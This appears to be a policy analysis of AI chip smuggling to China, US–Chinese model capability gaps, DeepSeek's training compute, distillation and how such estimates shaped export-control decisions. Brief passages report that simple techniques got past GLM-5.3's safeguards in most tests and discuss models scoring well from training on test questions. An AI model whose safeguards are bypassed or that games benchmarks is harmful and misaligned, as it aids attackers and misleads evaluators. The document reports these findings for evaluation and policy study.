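The reaction to the new rule suggests that the rental business was large. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article published on 4 December (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), collects reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks had paused related loans. Server makers had reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they could not ship machines already on order. These reports do not measure how much compute Chinese companies rented, and some operators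 may have been reacting to the new licence requirement for the region.

Analysts have to look for different evidence when chips are rented. Leases, loan documents and company accounts can identify a tenant, while satellite pictures and power connections help analysts estimate the size of the site. This evidence was fairly easy to find while such rentals were legal. Tenants that now need a licence have a reason to rent through a company whose ownership is harder to trace. The controls also leave a gap for data centres in the United States, because a chip sold and installed there has not been exported. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres there and use them from abroad.

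An estimate of China's usable compute should include rented chips, but an estimate of smuggling should not. An analyst who starts with Chinese companies' total use of Nvidia chips and counts every chip without an export licence as smuggled will greatly overestimate smuggling.

### From known cases to a total

The most reliable way to estimate the total is to add up known cases. The Florida indictment covers 400 A100s that reached China. At about $32,000 a chip, the $160 million in the Texas case would be about 5,000 chips, though some of them never left the United States. In the far larger New York case, prosecutors said the Southeast Asian company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers. If an eight-chip server costs $400,000, that is about 50,000 chips, although prosecutors did not say that all of them went to China.

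One indictment could therefore raise the total about tenfold, years after some of the shipments. A sum of known cases is a lower bound, and it rises when prosecutors finish cases rather than when smuggling increases. To be a valid lower bound, it should exclude failed attempts and count a shipment only once if two cases mention it.

Analysts can instead subtract the chips they can locate from the chips that Nvidia sold:

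*missing chips = chips sold − chips located outside China − chips in transit or storage*

Subtracting the chips analysts have located from the chips sold can capture smuggling that no investigator has found, but a small error in either count can cause a large error in the difference. Suppose Nvidia sold 5 million chips, analysts located 4.7 million, and none were in transit. The difference is 300,000. If the sales figure could be wrong by 2 per cent and the count of located chips by 5 per cent, the true difference could be anything from less than zero to 635,000. Missing chips may also be in private data centres that nobody has reported. Analysts are more likely to overlook a real data centre than to count one that doesn't exist, so the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

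A third approach counts the smuggled chips in public cases and asks experts to estimate what share of smuggling investigators discover. If public cases account for 20,000 chips and investigators discover between 5 and 50 per cent of smuggling, the total is between 40,000 and 400,000. This range reflects the uncertainty, but nearly all of its width comes from the experts' guess about the share discovered.

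The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The estimate relied on press reports and other public evidence, and it was given as a range because no one could observe the total. A month before the paper was published, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had said that there was no evidence of any diversion. That claim can no longer be defended after the guilty pleas in Texas, but the pleas don't come close to confirming the median estimate.

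Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give a much higher figure. They write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The estimate is based largely on subtraction, as they say that for years they have seen many more GPUs leave the supply chain than data centres outside China can account for. It depends on private data that SemiAnalysis sells and that outsiders can't check.

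Comparing the two estimates requires converting gigawatts into numbers of chips. The 1.5 gigawatts would run between 750,000 and a million chips, assuming 1.5 kilowatts for each H100 and about 2 kilowatts for each newer Blackwell chip, including servers and cooling. If the firm counted only the 0.7 kilowatts that an H100 itself draws, the same figure would mean more than 2 million H100s.

Even 750,000 is over five times the CNAS median, but the SemiAnalysis figure appears to be a running total, while the CNAS estimate covers one year. Three years at the CNAS median would come to 420,000 chips. Nvidia has also sold many more chips each year since 2024, so smugglers have had more to divert. The remaining difference is well within the subtraction method's margin of error.

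Nanos and colleagues offer a second estimate, of at least $11 billion in 2026, based on public trade statistics. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China, mainly because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, China counts it as an import from Taiwan, while Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia.

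That explains how the gap can arise but does not prove smuggling, since the same customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues therefore divided value by quantity for the trade through Indonesia and Malaysia, and got an average of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit. An eight-chip AI server costs about $400,000, so the average suggests that the shipments contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues instead attribute it to a type of chip that costs $400,000, but no Nvidia chip costs nearly that much, and the category counts servers. At $400,000 a server, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips.

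The average could also come from a mix of AI cabinets and ordinary servers. One $3.5 million cabinet with 72 chips and eight servers at $10,000 each would average about $400,000 a unit. But AI hardware would make up nearly all of the value, so $11 billion would still buy about 220,000 chips. Licensed sales are a bigger problem. If any of Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed H200s travelled by this route, an analyst would have to subtract them before calling the rest smuggled.

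The trade estimate can also be too low, because it misses goods that importers declared as something else. Nanos and colleagues think the largest source of diverted chips is re-exports from the United States. They rightly leave chips rented in Malaysia out of the $11 billion.

Estimates of chip smuggling can depend heavily on facts that only investigators have, such as where Megaspeed's chips went. The company's $4.8 billion of purchases would be about 96,000 chips, at $400,000 for an eight-chip server. If all of them went to China, they would equal more than two thirds of the number CNAS thought most likely to have been smuggled there in 2024, although Megaspeed bought them over 20 months. If they are all still in Southeast Asian data centres, none of them count as smuggled, however many Chinese customers have used them.

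## Measuring how capable foreign AI models are

Analysts can know how many chips a country has without knowing what its developers have built with them. The evidence on AI models is often better than the evidence on chip factories. Nobody outside the Chinese chipmaker SMIC can test its factory directly, but many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. American testers can test such a model on thousands of tasks soon after its release, without asking the developer.

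Outsiders can test only the models that developers release, and developers keep some to themselves. Outsiders can see even less of what armed forces do with the models. The Center for a New American Security judged in *Red Lines* (2026) that leading Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that high energy use and slow responses had kept them from wide deployment. Test scores are good evidence for the claim about capability but almost none for the claim about deployment. Outsiders could also have fewer models to test, since Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

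### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, publishes the most detailed American evaluations. It uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a standard way. In SWE-Bench Verified, a model has to fix a reported bug in a real software project. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. CTF-Archive has 285 security puzzles, in which a model typically breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. In PortBench, a model rewrites a program in another programming language. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and keeps the tasks secret.

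CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of its test settings. Testers downloaded GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and ran it on rented Nvidia chips with Z.ai's recommended settings. They reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check their setup. They compared GLM-5.2 with American models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and switched off some of the American models' safeguards because a model that refuses a hacking task would otherwise appear unable to do it. On multi-step tasks, the models used similar software and had a fixed budget.

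Small changes in the test set-up can affect scores. Without a prompt that Z.ai supplied, scores on the maths tests were 5 to 10 per cent lower, which is more than the difference between GLM-5.2 and the best American model on any of those tests.

CAISI also compares the total cost of tasks that both models solve, because the price per token (a word or piece of a word) can mislead. One model may write far more tokens than another to solve the same problem. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro, it chose OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini as the closest American match in ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more than GPT-5.4 mini's. In September 2025 an American model had cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an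 announcement from NIST, CAISI's parent institute.

### The results since September 2025

That first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found it only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. It evaluated V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in 2026. The table gives each Chinese model's score in per cent, followed by the score of the best publicly released American model in the same comparison.

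| Chinese model and date of results | SWE-Bench Verified | GPQA | OTIS-AIME (maths) | Security puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.1, September 2025 | 55 / 67 | 79 / 87 | 78 / 92 | 40 / 74 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | 56 / 67 | 84 / 87 | 84 / 92 | 40 / 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | 74 / 81 | 90 / 96 | 97 / 100 | 32 / 71 |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | 75 / 87 | 91 / 96 | 99 / 100 | 39 / 71 |

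CAISI changed its set of security puzzles between the second and third rows, so V4 Pro's lower score does not mean it was worse than its predecessors. By mid-2026 Chinese models had nearly caught up on exam questions, on which all the leading models scored close to full marks, but they were much further behind on security and long programming jobs. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.

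In July Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) joined CAISI to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were public. They could run only a few security tests because of how the model was hosted. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, in which models try to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 tasks, whereas the best models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 out of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

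CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 on ExploitBench two weeks earlier, with a standard error of 0.9. The difference of nearly three points suggests that the stated standard errors do not cover all the variation between rounds of testing.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3's security skills, published on 17 September, called it the most capable open-weight model for such work. They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of tests. Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but government testers at Japan's AI safety institute also found a large improvement, with GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at developing attack code as the previous model, according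 to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *China's open AI GLM-5.3* (2026).

CAISI may not be free to publish everything it finds. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing assessments. Two of its leaders had left since April. CAISI had also reportedly stopped publishing results on censorship, which it was supposed to study under the AI Action Plan. If officials can hold back results they dislike, the published evaluations may not be a fair sample of its findings.

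### From scores to months

Analysts often express the difference between countries as a delay:

*gap = release date of the Chinese model − date when a US model first reached the same score*

To get a single score for each model, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school testing. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))*

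CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. It then converts ability into points. A model with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, plus or minus 28, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI found that V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, in August 2025.

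If GPT-5 also stood at about 800 points, the best American models had gained roughly 58 points a month since its release. At that rate, CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro equals only about half a month of progress. The choice of benchmarks matters far more. On the tests in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did worst, but it could still have favoured kinds of work at which American models are strong.

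The gap also varies by subject. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be level overall with an American model from December 2025, six months earlier, and level on security with one from February 2026, four months earlier. Converting a score gap into months depends on how fast American models improve. If they improved twice as fast, a 460-point gap would equal four months instead of eight.

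A model may also score well because its training data included the test questions. Many benchmarks are public, so developers can pick up the questions by accident when they collect text from the web. Testers check for this by comparing scores on public and secret benchmarks. GLM-5.2 was four points behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but 18 points behind on PortBench, which is secret. Training on test questions could explain the difference, but so could a real weakness on longer tasks, since PortBench involves rewriting a whole program and SWE-Bench Verified involves repairing one fault.

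Unreleased models make the gap between American and Chinese AI hard to measure. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but limited its release because of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 reached similar skills about five months after that announcement, but the gap would be shorter if counted from the first general release of an American model with those skills. The real gap could also be longer if American companies had stronger models they had not announced, or shorter if Chinese companies had unreleased models.

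### Estimates from other groups

UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the leading models on security. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February, but on long simulated attacks it matched only one from the previous November. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

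Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into an index, reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. *Red Lines* gave a range of three to 12 months.

Other estimates give the gap between American and Chinese models in percentages or points. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent in October. *Chinese AI in close pursuit of the US* (Park, 2026), in South Korea's Electronic Times, reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth in the world that month, three points behind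 the best American model.

A model that scores slightly lower than another can still be many months behind it. GLM-5.2 averaged one point below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's three maths tests, but 25 points below it on the two security tests. An index mostly made up of tests that the leading models have nearly mastered will show a small gap even if Chinese models are far behind on harder tasks.

The most recent judgements differ partly because they concern different skills. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months. The House Homeland Security Committee wrote that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in critical areas, particularly hacking. Chinese models could be nine months behind overall but closer in hacking. CAISI's and UK AISI's figures of four to eight months are the better guide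 to mid-2026, because both bodies name the models and tasks behind their figures. None of these figures shows how much of the gap is due to export controls.

### What DeepSeek spent and which chips it used

To estimate what went into a model, analysts start with what its developer has published. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, became famous for its training cost of about $5.6 million, which alarmed many people in Washington. In its technical report, DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying the 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time it used by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

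The report says that the $5.6 million leaves out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which would have cost about $61 million at a rough price of $30,000 each, not counting servers or cables. The $5.6 million covers one training run, so it is not comparable with an American company's total spending.

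As the cost of that one run, the figure is plausible. Analysts use a simple formula to estimate how many calculations a run needed:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens*

V3 uses 37 billion parameters (mostly weights) for each token, and DeepSeek says that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. The main training stage took 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged about 343 trillion calculations a second. This is 35 per cent of an H800's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or 17 per cent in the faster 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Neither rate is suspiciously high. Outsiders can check the number of parameters in the weights, but they have to rely on DeepSeek for the number of tokens.

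The formula cannot show which chips DeepSeek used, because the banned H100 calculates as fast as the H800. The engineering is a better clue, because DeepSeek worked hard to reduce the time chips spent waiting for data, as the H800's slower links would require. Its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication and sent the data for each token to no more than four servers. Some of this would also help on H100s, but the link speed in the report fits the H800 much better. DeepSeek later published much of the code, which makes it less likely that the company invented this account to hide its use of banned chips.

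Even a convincing account of one training run reveals little about what other chips the company owned. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation, but thought that only about 10,000 were H100s, another 10,000 were H800s, and many of the rest were H20s. DeepSeek could have bought H800s legally until October 2023 and H20s until the spring of 2025, so SemiAnalysis's estimate implied far fewer banned chips than Wang's.

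In June 2025, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither published its evidence, and both could have been right if they were describing different sets of chips.

The dispute has continued with DeepSeek's newer models. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that the company had trained its next model on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. The official thought the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of their use, but would not say how the government knew. DeepSeek released V4 two months later.

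CAISI ran V4 Pro on Nvidia's H200 and on the B200, a Blackwell chip, and the model also runs on Huawei's Ascend systems. A model's ability to run on a chip is therefore poor evidence that its developer trained it on that chip. Purchase records or an account from someone inside the data centre would be much better evidence.

### Distillation

Developers can also use other companies' models to improve their own. In distillation, they send a stronger model many questions and train their own model to give similar answers. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their outputs to build competing models, and neither offers its services in China.

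In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. In November the House Homeland Security Committee wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from, to copy the abilities of American models.

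The best evidence of copying is in the American companies' records, where investigators can look for linked accounts that send thousands of similar questions. Outsiders mostly rely on resemblances between models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because the web now contains a lot of text written by American models, and any developer may collect it.

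It is harder to say how much the copying helped. If the average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion, about 0.2 per cent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. The Chinese companies would still have needed the chips for their main training. But the later stages, in which a model learns to reason and use tools, need far less data, and good answers could help a lot there. The number of exchanges does not establish the committee's conclusion that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on abilities taken from American models, though it may be true.

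Distillation makes test scores a poorer guide to what a company could achieve independently. A developer that trains on a rival model's answers can reach a given score sooner, so the gap in months shrinks even if its own research is no better. The copied ability may also be uneven. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that Kimi K3's weak security results support such allegations. American models refuse many hacking requests, so a company copying them would collect fewer answers of that kind. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into training Kimi K3 for security work.

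The origin of GLM-5.3's skills makes little difference to the risk from hackers, because a copied skill is as dangerous as an original one, but it matters a great deal for estimating what Z.ai could build without American models. If American companies manage to block the copying, how quickly later Chinese models improve will be better evidence for that estimate than any score so far.

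## How evidence becomes an official judgement and a decision

Someone has to combine teardowns, customs records and model tests into a judgement before a president or a Commerce Secretary can use them. American intelligence agencies do this under written rules, but those rules do not cover the White House or the Commerce Department, whose officials produced the two best-known government estimates of Huawei's output in 2025.

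### From separate reports to an agreed text

Suppose a policymaker asks whether a Chinese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) can make 7 nm chips in volume. An analyst might have an engineer's secret account, import records for etching machines and a newspaper story with two unnamed sources. The analyst asks where each source's information came from, how old it is and whether anyone had a reason to mislead. The engineer may know one production line well but nothing about the next building. The analyst counts two reports that share a source as one, which is why the near-identical sentences in the Jefferies and SemiAnalysis articles on Huawei matter.

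The analyst then compares explanations. The foundry may be producing in volume, or it may be making a small batch at a heavy loss. Another company may have made the chips, as TSMC did for Huawei's accelerator. A new factory building fits all three explanations, so it does little to show which is right. Steady purchases of the chemicals that every wafer uses up would be more useful evidence, because a small batch would not need a steady supply.

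When the National Intelligence Council writes a paper on behalf of the whole intelligence community, it sends the draft to the other agencies, whose representatives argue over the wording. An agency that still disagrees can have its dissent printed. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, the Energy Department's intelligence office disputed the view that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, and the State Department's analysts also doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States went to war despite these dissents, which proved correct.

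### Directive 203

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Iraq estimate, Congress passed a law in 2004 that required checks on the quality and political independence of intelligence analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) put these requirements into Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine rules of method, known as tradecraft standards, under which analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate facts from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain any change from earlier papers. They should also tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. A Senate bill, S. 4615, would put the directive into law.

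Analysts who express a probability in words must use one of two sets of terms:

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

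When the agencies wrote in 2025 that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy for AI, they meant the probability was at least 95 per cent.

Confidence, unlike probability, describes how well a judgement is supported by the evidence, the reasoning and the analyst's knowledge of the subject. Someone who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that it has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. An analyst who has only one old report on a foundry might also give a probability of 50 per cent, but with low confidence, because the next report could easily change the estimate. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence because readers tend to confuse them.

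The confusion has persisted anyway. The directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence, so agencies have used different criteria. Likelihood and confidence also overlap, because an analyst with weak evidence should usually not call anything almost certain. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried a more explicit system, with percentages for the judgement and letters for the sources, but soon dropped it.

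### What one chip can prove

Suppose the analyst gives a 20 per cent chance that the foundry can make 7 nm chips in volume, meaning at least a million a year. A laboratory then takes apart a product bought in a shop and finds one of the foundry's 7 nm chips inside. The analyst thinks this find would be 90 per cent likely if the foundry could make the chips in volume and 30 per cent likely if it could not.

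In 100 situations like this one, the foundry would have volume production in 20, and the laboratory would find a chip in 18 of those. It would also find one in 24 of the other 80. Volume production would therefore lie behind 18 of the 42 finds:

*new estimate = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 43%*

If the laboratory has identified the maker correctly, the chip proves that the process exists. It does not prove that output is large, because a foundry can sell a small batch to test the process or impress its government. The estimated probability has doubled from 20 per cent, which was on the border between "very unlikely" and "unlikely" in the directive's terms, but it is still "unlikely". The analyst should state the change outright, because a reader could otherwise see the same word before and after it.

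The estimate depends heavily on the 30 per cent probability assigned to a find without volume production. If that probability were 10 per cent, the estimate would rise to 69 per cent. If it were 60 per cent, the estimate would fall to 27 per cent. Analysts who disagree about the foundry could usefully argue about this probability, which depends on how often companies sell chips from small batches.

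A second chip from another shop would add little, because it could easily come from the same batch. Sales figures would be stronger evidence. Suppose the product sells by the million for six months, and the analyst considers this 90 per cent likely if the chip is in volume production and 5 per cent likely if it is not. The estimated probability of volume production then rises from 43 to about 93 per cent.

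### Where the time goes

An official judgement can take months, even when the calculation behind it takes minutes. Much of the delay comes before anyone starts writing, because agencies assign agents and satellites according to priorities set in advance. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that most collection and analysis still went to traditional security threats rather than economic competition. An agency can move a satellite quickly, but recruiting someone inside a chip company may take years.

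Secrecy slows the later steps. If a paper draws on an intercepted message, only people with the right clearance can read it, and the agency that collected the message has to approve a less secret version. The Cipher Brief called for more BIS staff to hold clearances so that they could help decide what the agencies look for. Coordination adds more time because each agency has to review the text, but these reviews can catch mistakes, such as counting dies as finished chips.

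According to The Cipher Brief, analysts must go through a burdensome approval process before they approach American companies directly, because the agencies treat such contact as intelligence collection. Limits on what spy agencies may gather at home protect Americans' privacy, but they can also slow analysis. An analyst might spend weeks inferring from import records whether a Chinese factory could run an American etching machine without the manufacturer's spare parts, when an engineer at that manufacturer might know the answer in ten minutes.

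Chips and models change on a similar timescale. Huawei introduced the Ascend 950PR in March 2026, and Epoch AI expected the 950DT to follow in the last quarter of the year. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI had assessed its successor by 17 September. A 90-day study of GLM-5.2 that started on the day of its release would have finished at about the time its successor appeared. CAISI published its results on GLM-5.2 in July, but it could download the model and did not need several agencies to agree on a text.

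Policymakers don't always wait for new analysis before they decide. Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei* reports that the White House approved H200 sales after weeks of internal review. Analysts can influence a decision made that quickly only if they have already done most of the analysis.

### The H20: banned in April, released in July

When the administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the government had cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. That argument did not depend on how many chips Huawei could make.

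In June, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler estimated that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. He was answering lawmakers who feared that China was gaining ground, but he also warned against "a false sense of security", Bloomberg Law reported. The same month, White House adviser David Sacks said China was only one and a half to two years behind in chip design and that Huawei might soon export its chips, according to Jacobs in *US tech czar warns China is only two years behind*. Both men could have been right, because Huawei could design good chips and still lack the factories to make many of them.

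In July the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spent months lobbying for this, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chip was part of the trade deal on rare-earth magnets. More than 20 former national security officials and five Democratic senators asked the government to reverse the decision, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025).

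The government then demanded 15 per cent of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) wrote that this turned export controls into something like a bargaining chip, and quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asking why the model should not be extended to other industries. The payment does not make the chip less useful to the Chinese military. On the public evidence, trade and lobbying explain the H20's release better than any new estimate of Huawei's output does.

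### The H200: approved because of Huawei

Estimates of Huawei's strength mattered much more in December 2025, when President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the discussions, who said Trump had concluded that the sales carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered comparable systems. Officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to selling it everything in an attempt to overwhelm Huawei.

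White House officials relied on a comparison of two large systems. Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025) reports that they judged Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 to be on a par with Nvidia's NVL72, which uses the newer Blackwell chips. They also considered their estimate of "a few million" 910Cs for 2026.

Nvidia had given the government its own report, which, according to The Wire China, contained no new modelling and relied on outside groups such as CSIS, SemiAnalysis and Morgan Stanley. Nvidia warned that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". But its forecast for the 910C was far below the White House's. It expected SMIC to have made just over 700,000 by the end of 2026, with production reaching 50,000 a month. Nvidia's closest figure to the White House's was a forecast of several million of the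 weaker 910B for 2027.

BIS wrote the decision into its licensing rules in January 2026. Matt Pottinger, a White House adviser on Asia in Trump's first term, then told a congressional hearing that the administration was on the "wrong track" (BusinessWorld, *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*). In July, Kessler told Congress that exports had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

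The government had not formally reversed the H200 decision by early December 2026, although Nvidia had stopped shipping the chip to China. Rhodium Group treated withdrawing the licences only as a possible future step. The November rule on remote access tightened policy, but no new estimate of Huawei's output prompted it. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang, who had acknowledged a close relationship with a Megaspeed executive. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

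### Was denial pointless?

Supporters of H200 sales argue that withholding a chip achieves little if Huawei can supply something similar. They also argue that sales would take revenue from Huawei and keep Chinese developers using CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, while a ban would push them toward Chinese chips. Together, these arguments require Huawei's chips to be good enough that the H200 adds little to China's abilities, yet still inferior enough that Chinese companies want to buy the H200. Both conditions can hold for a while, particularly if Huawei is improving quickly, but evidence for one tends to weaken the case for the other.

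Days after the approval, Sacks said that China was rejecting the H200 in favour of domestic chips, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. That counted against the plan to keep China dependent on American chips. It did not prove that Huawei's chips were as good as the H200, because Beijing might accept worse chips for a time to build up its own industry. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that Beijing will pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington sells, and will use American chips in the meantime.

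Opponents of the sales say officials overstated both the quality and output of Huawei's chips. The House Select Committee on China pointed out in its letter to Lutnick that CloudMatrix beats the NVL72 only by using more than five times as many chips. Each CloudMatrix uses 384 910Cs, so 600,000 of the chips would fill about 1,560 systems. The Council on Foreign Relations cites DeepSeek researchers who found that one 910C performed about 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100, which has slower memory than the H200.

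Opponents also compare Huawei's output with Nvidia's worldwide production, of which it is a few per cent. The comparison shows that Huawei couldn't meet global demand, but not how much the H200 would add to China's supply. If each of the roughly 879,000 chips that BIS licensed did as many calculations as an H100, together they would provide about as much computing power as all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If they had all arrived, the chips would have roughly doubled that part of China's supply, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that blocking the sales was pointless.

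Huawei's future output would still affect how much the controls achieve. Rhodium Group modelled the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to that available to Chinese firms in 2030. If Chinese chip production grows slowly, the ratio is 17 to 1 with strict controls and 5 to 1 with a looser policy. If it grows quickly, the ratios are 5 to 1 and 3 to 1. In this model, faster growth in Chinese production greatly reduces the benefit of strict controls but does not eliminate it.

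### Choosing numbers to fit a policy

The government's figures changed in the direction that suited its policy. Commerce gave its figure of at most 200,000 while the H20 was restricted. Six months later, White House officials used their figure of a few million to justify selling a better chip. The figures cover different years, and SMIC was expanding, but Patel and colleagues expected its advanced capacity to grow by only a third in 2026, which cannot explain a tenfold rise in output. Officials may have assumed better yields, or that a larger share of SMIC's wafers would go to accelerators, but they have not published their reasoning.

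A figure from an interested party can still be useful. Nvidia's report put Huawei's 2025 sales at 1 million chips, much closer to IDC's later count than Commerce's figure was. The report was misleading mainly because it omitted the difference in performance between Nvidia's chips and Huawei's, and gave no date for its warning that Huawei's sales would soar.

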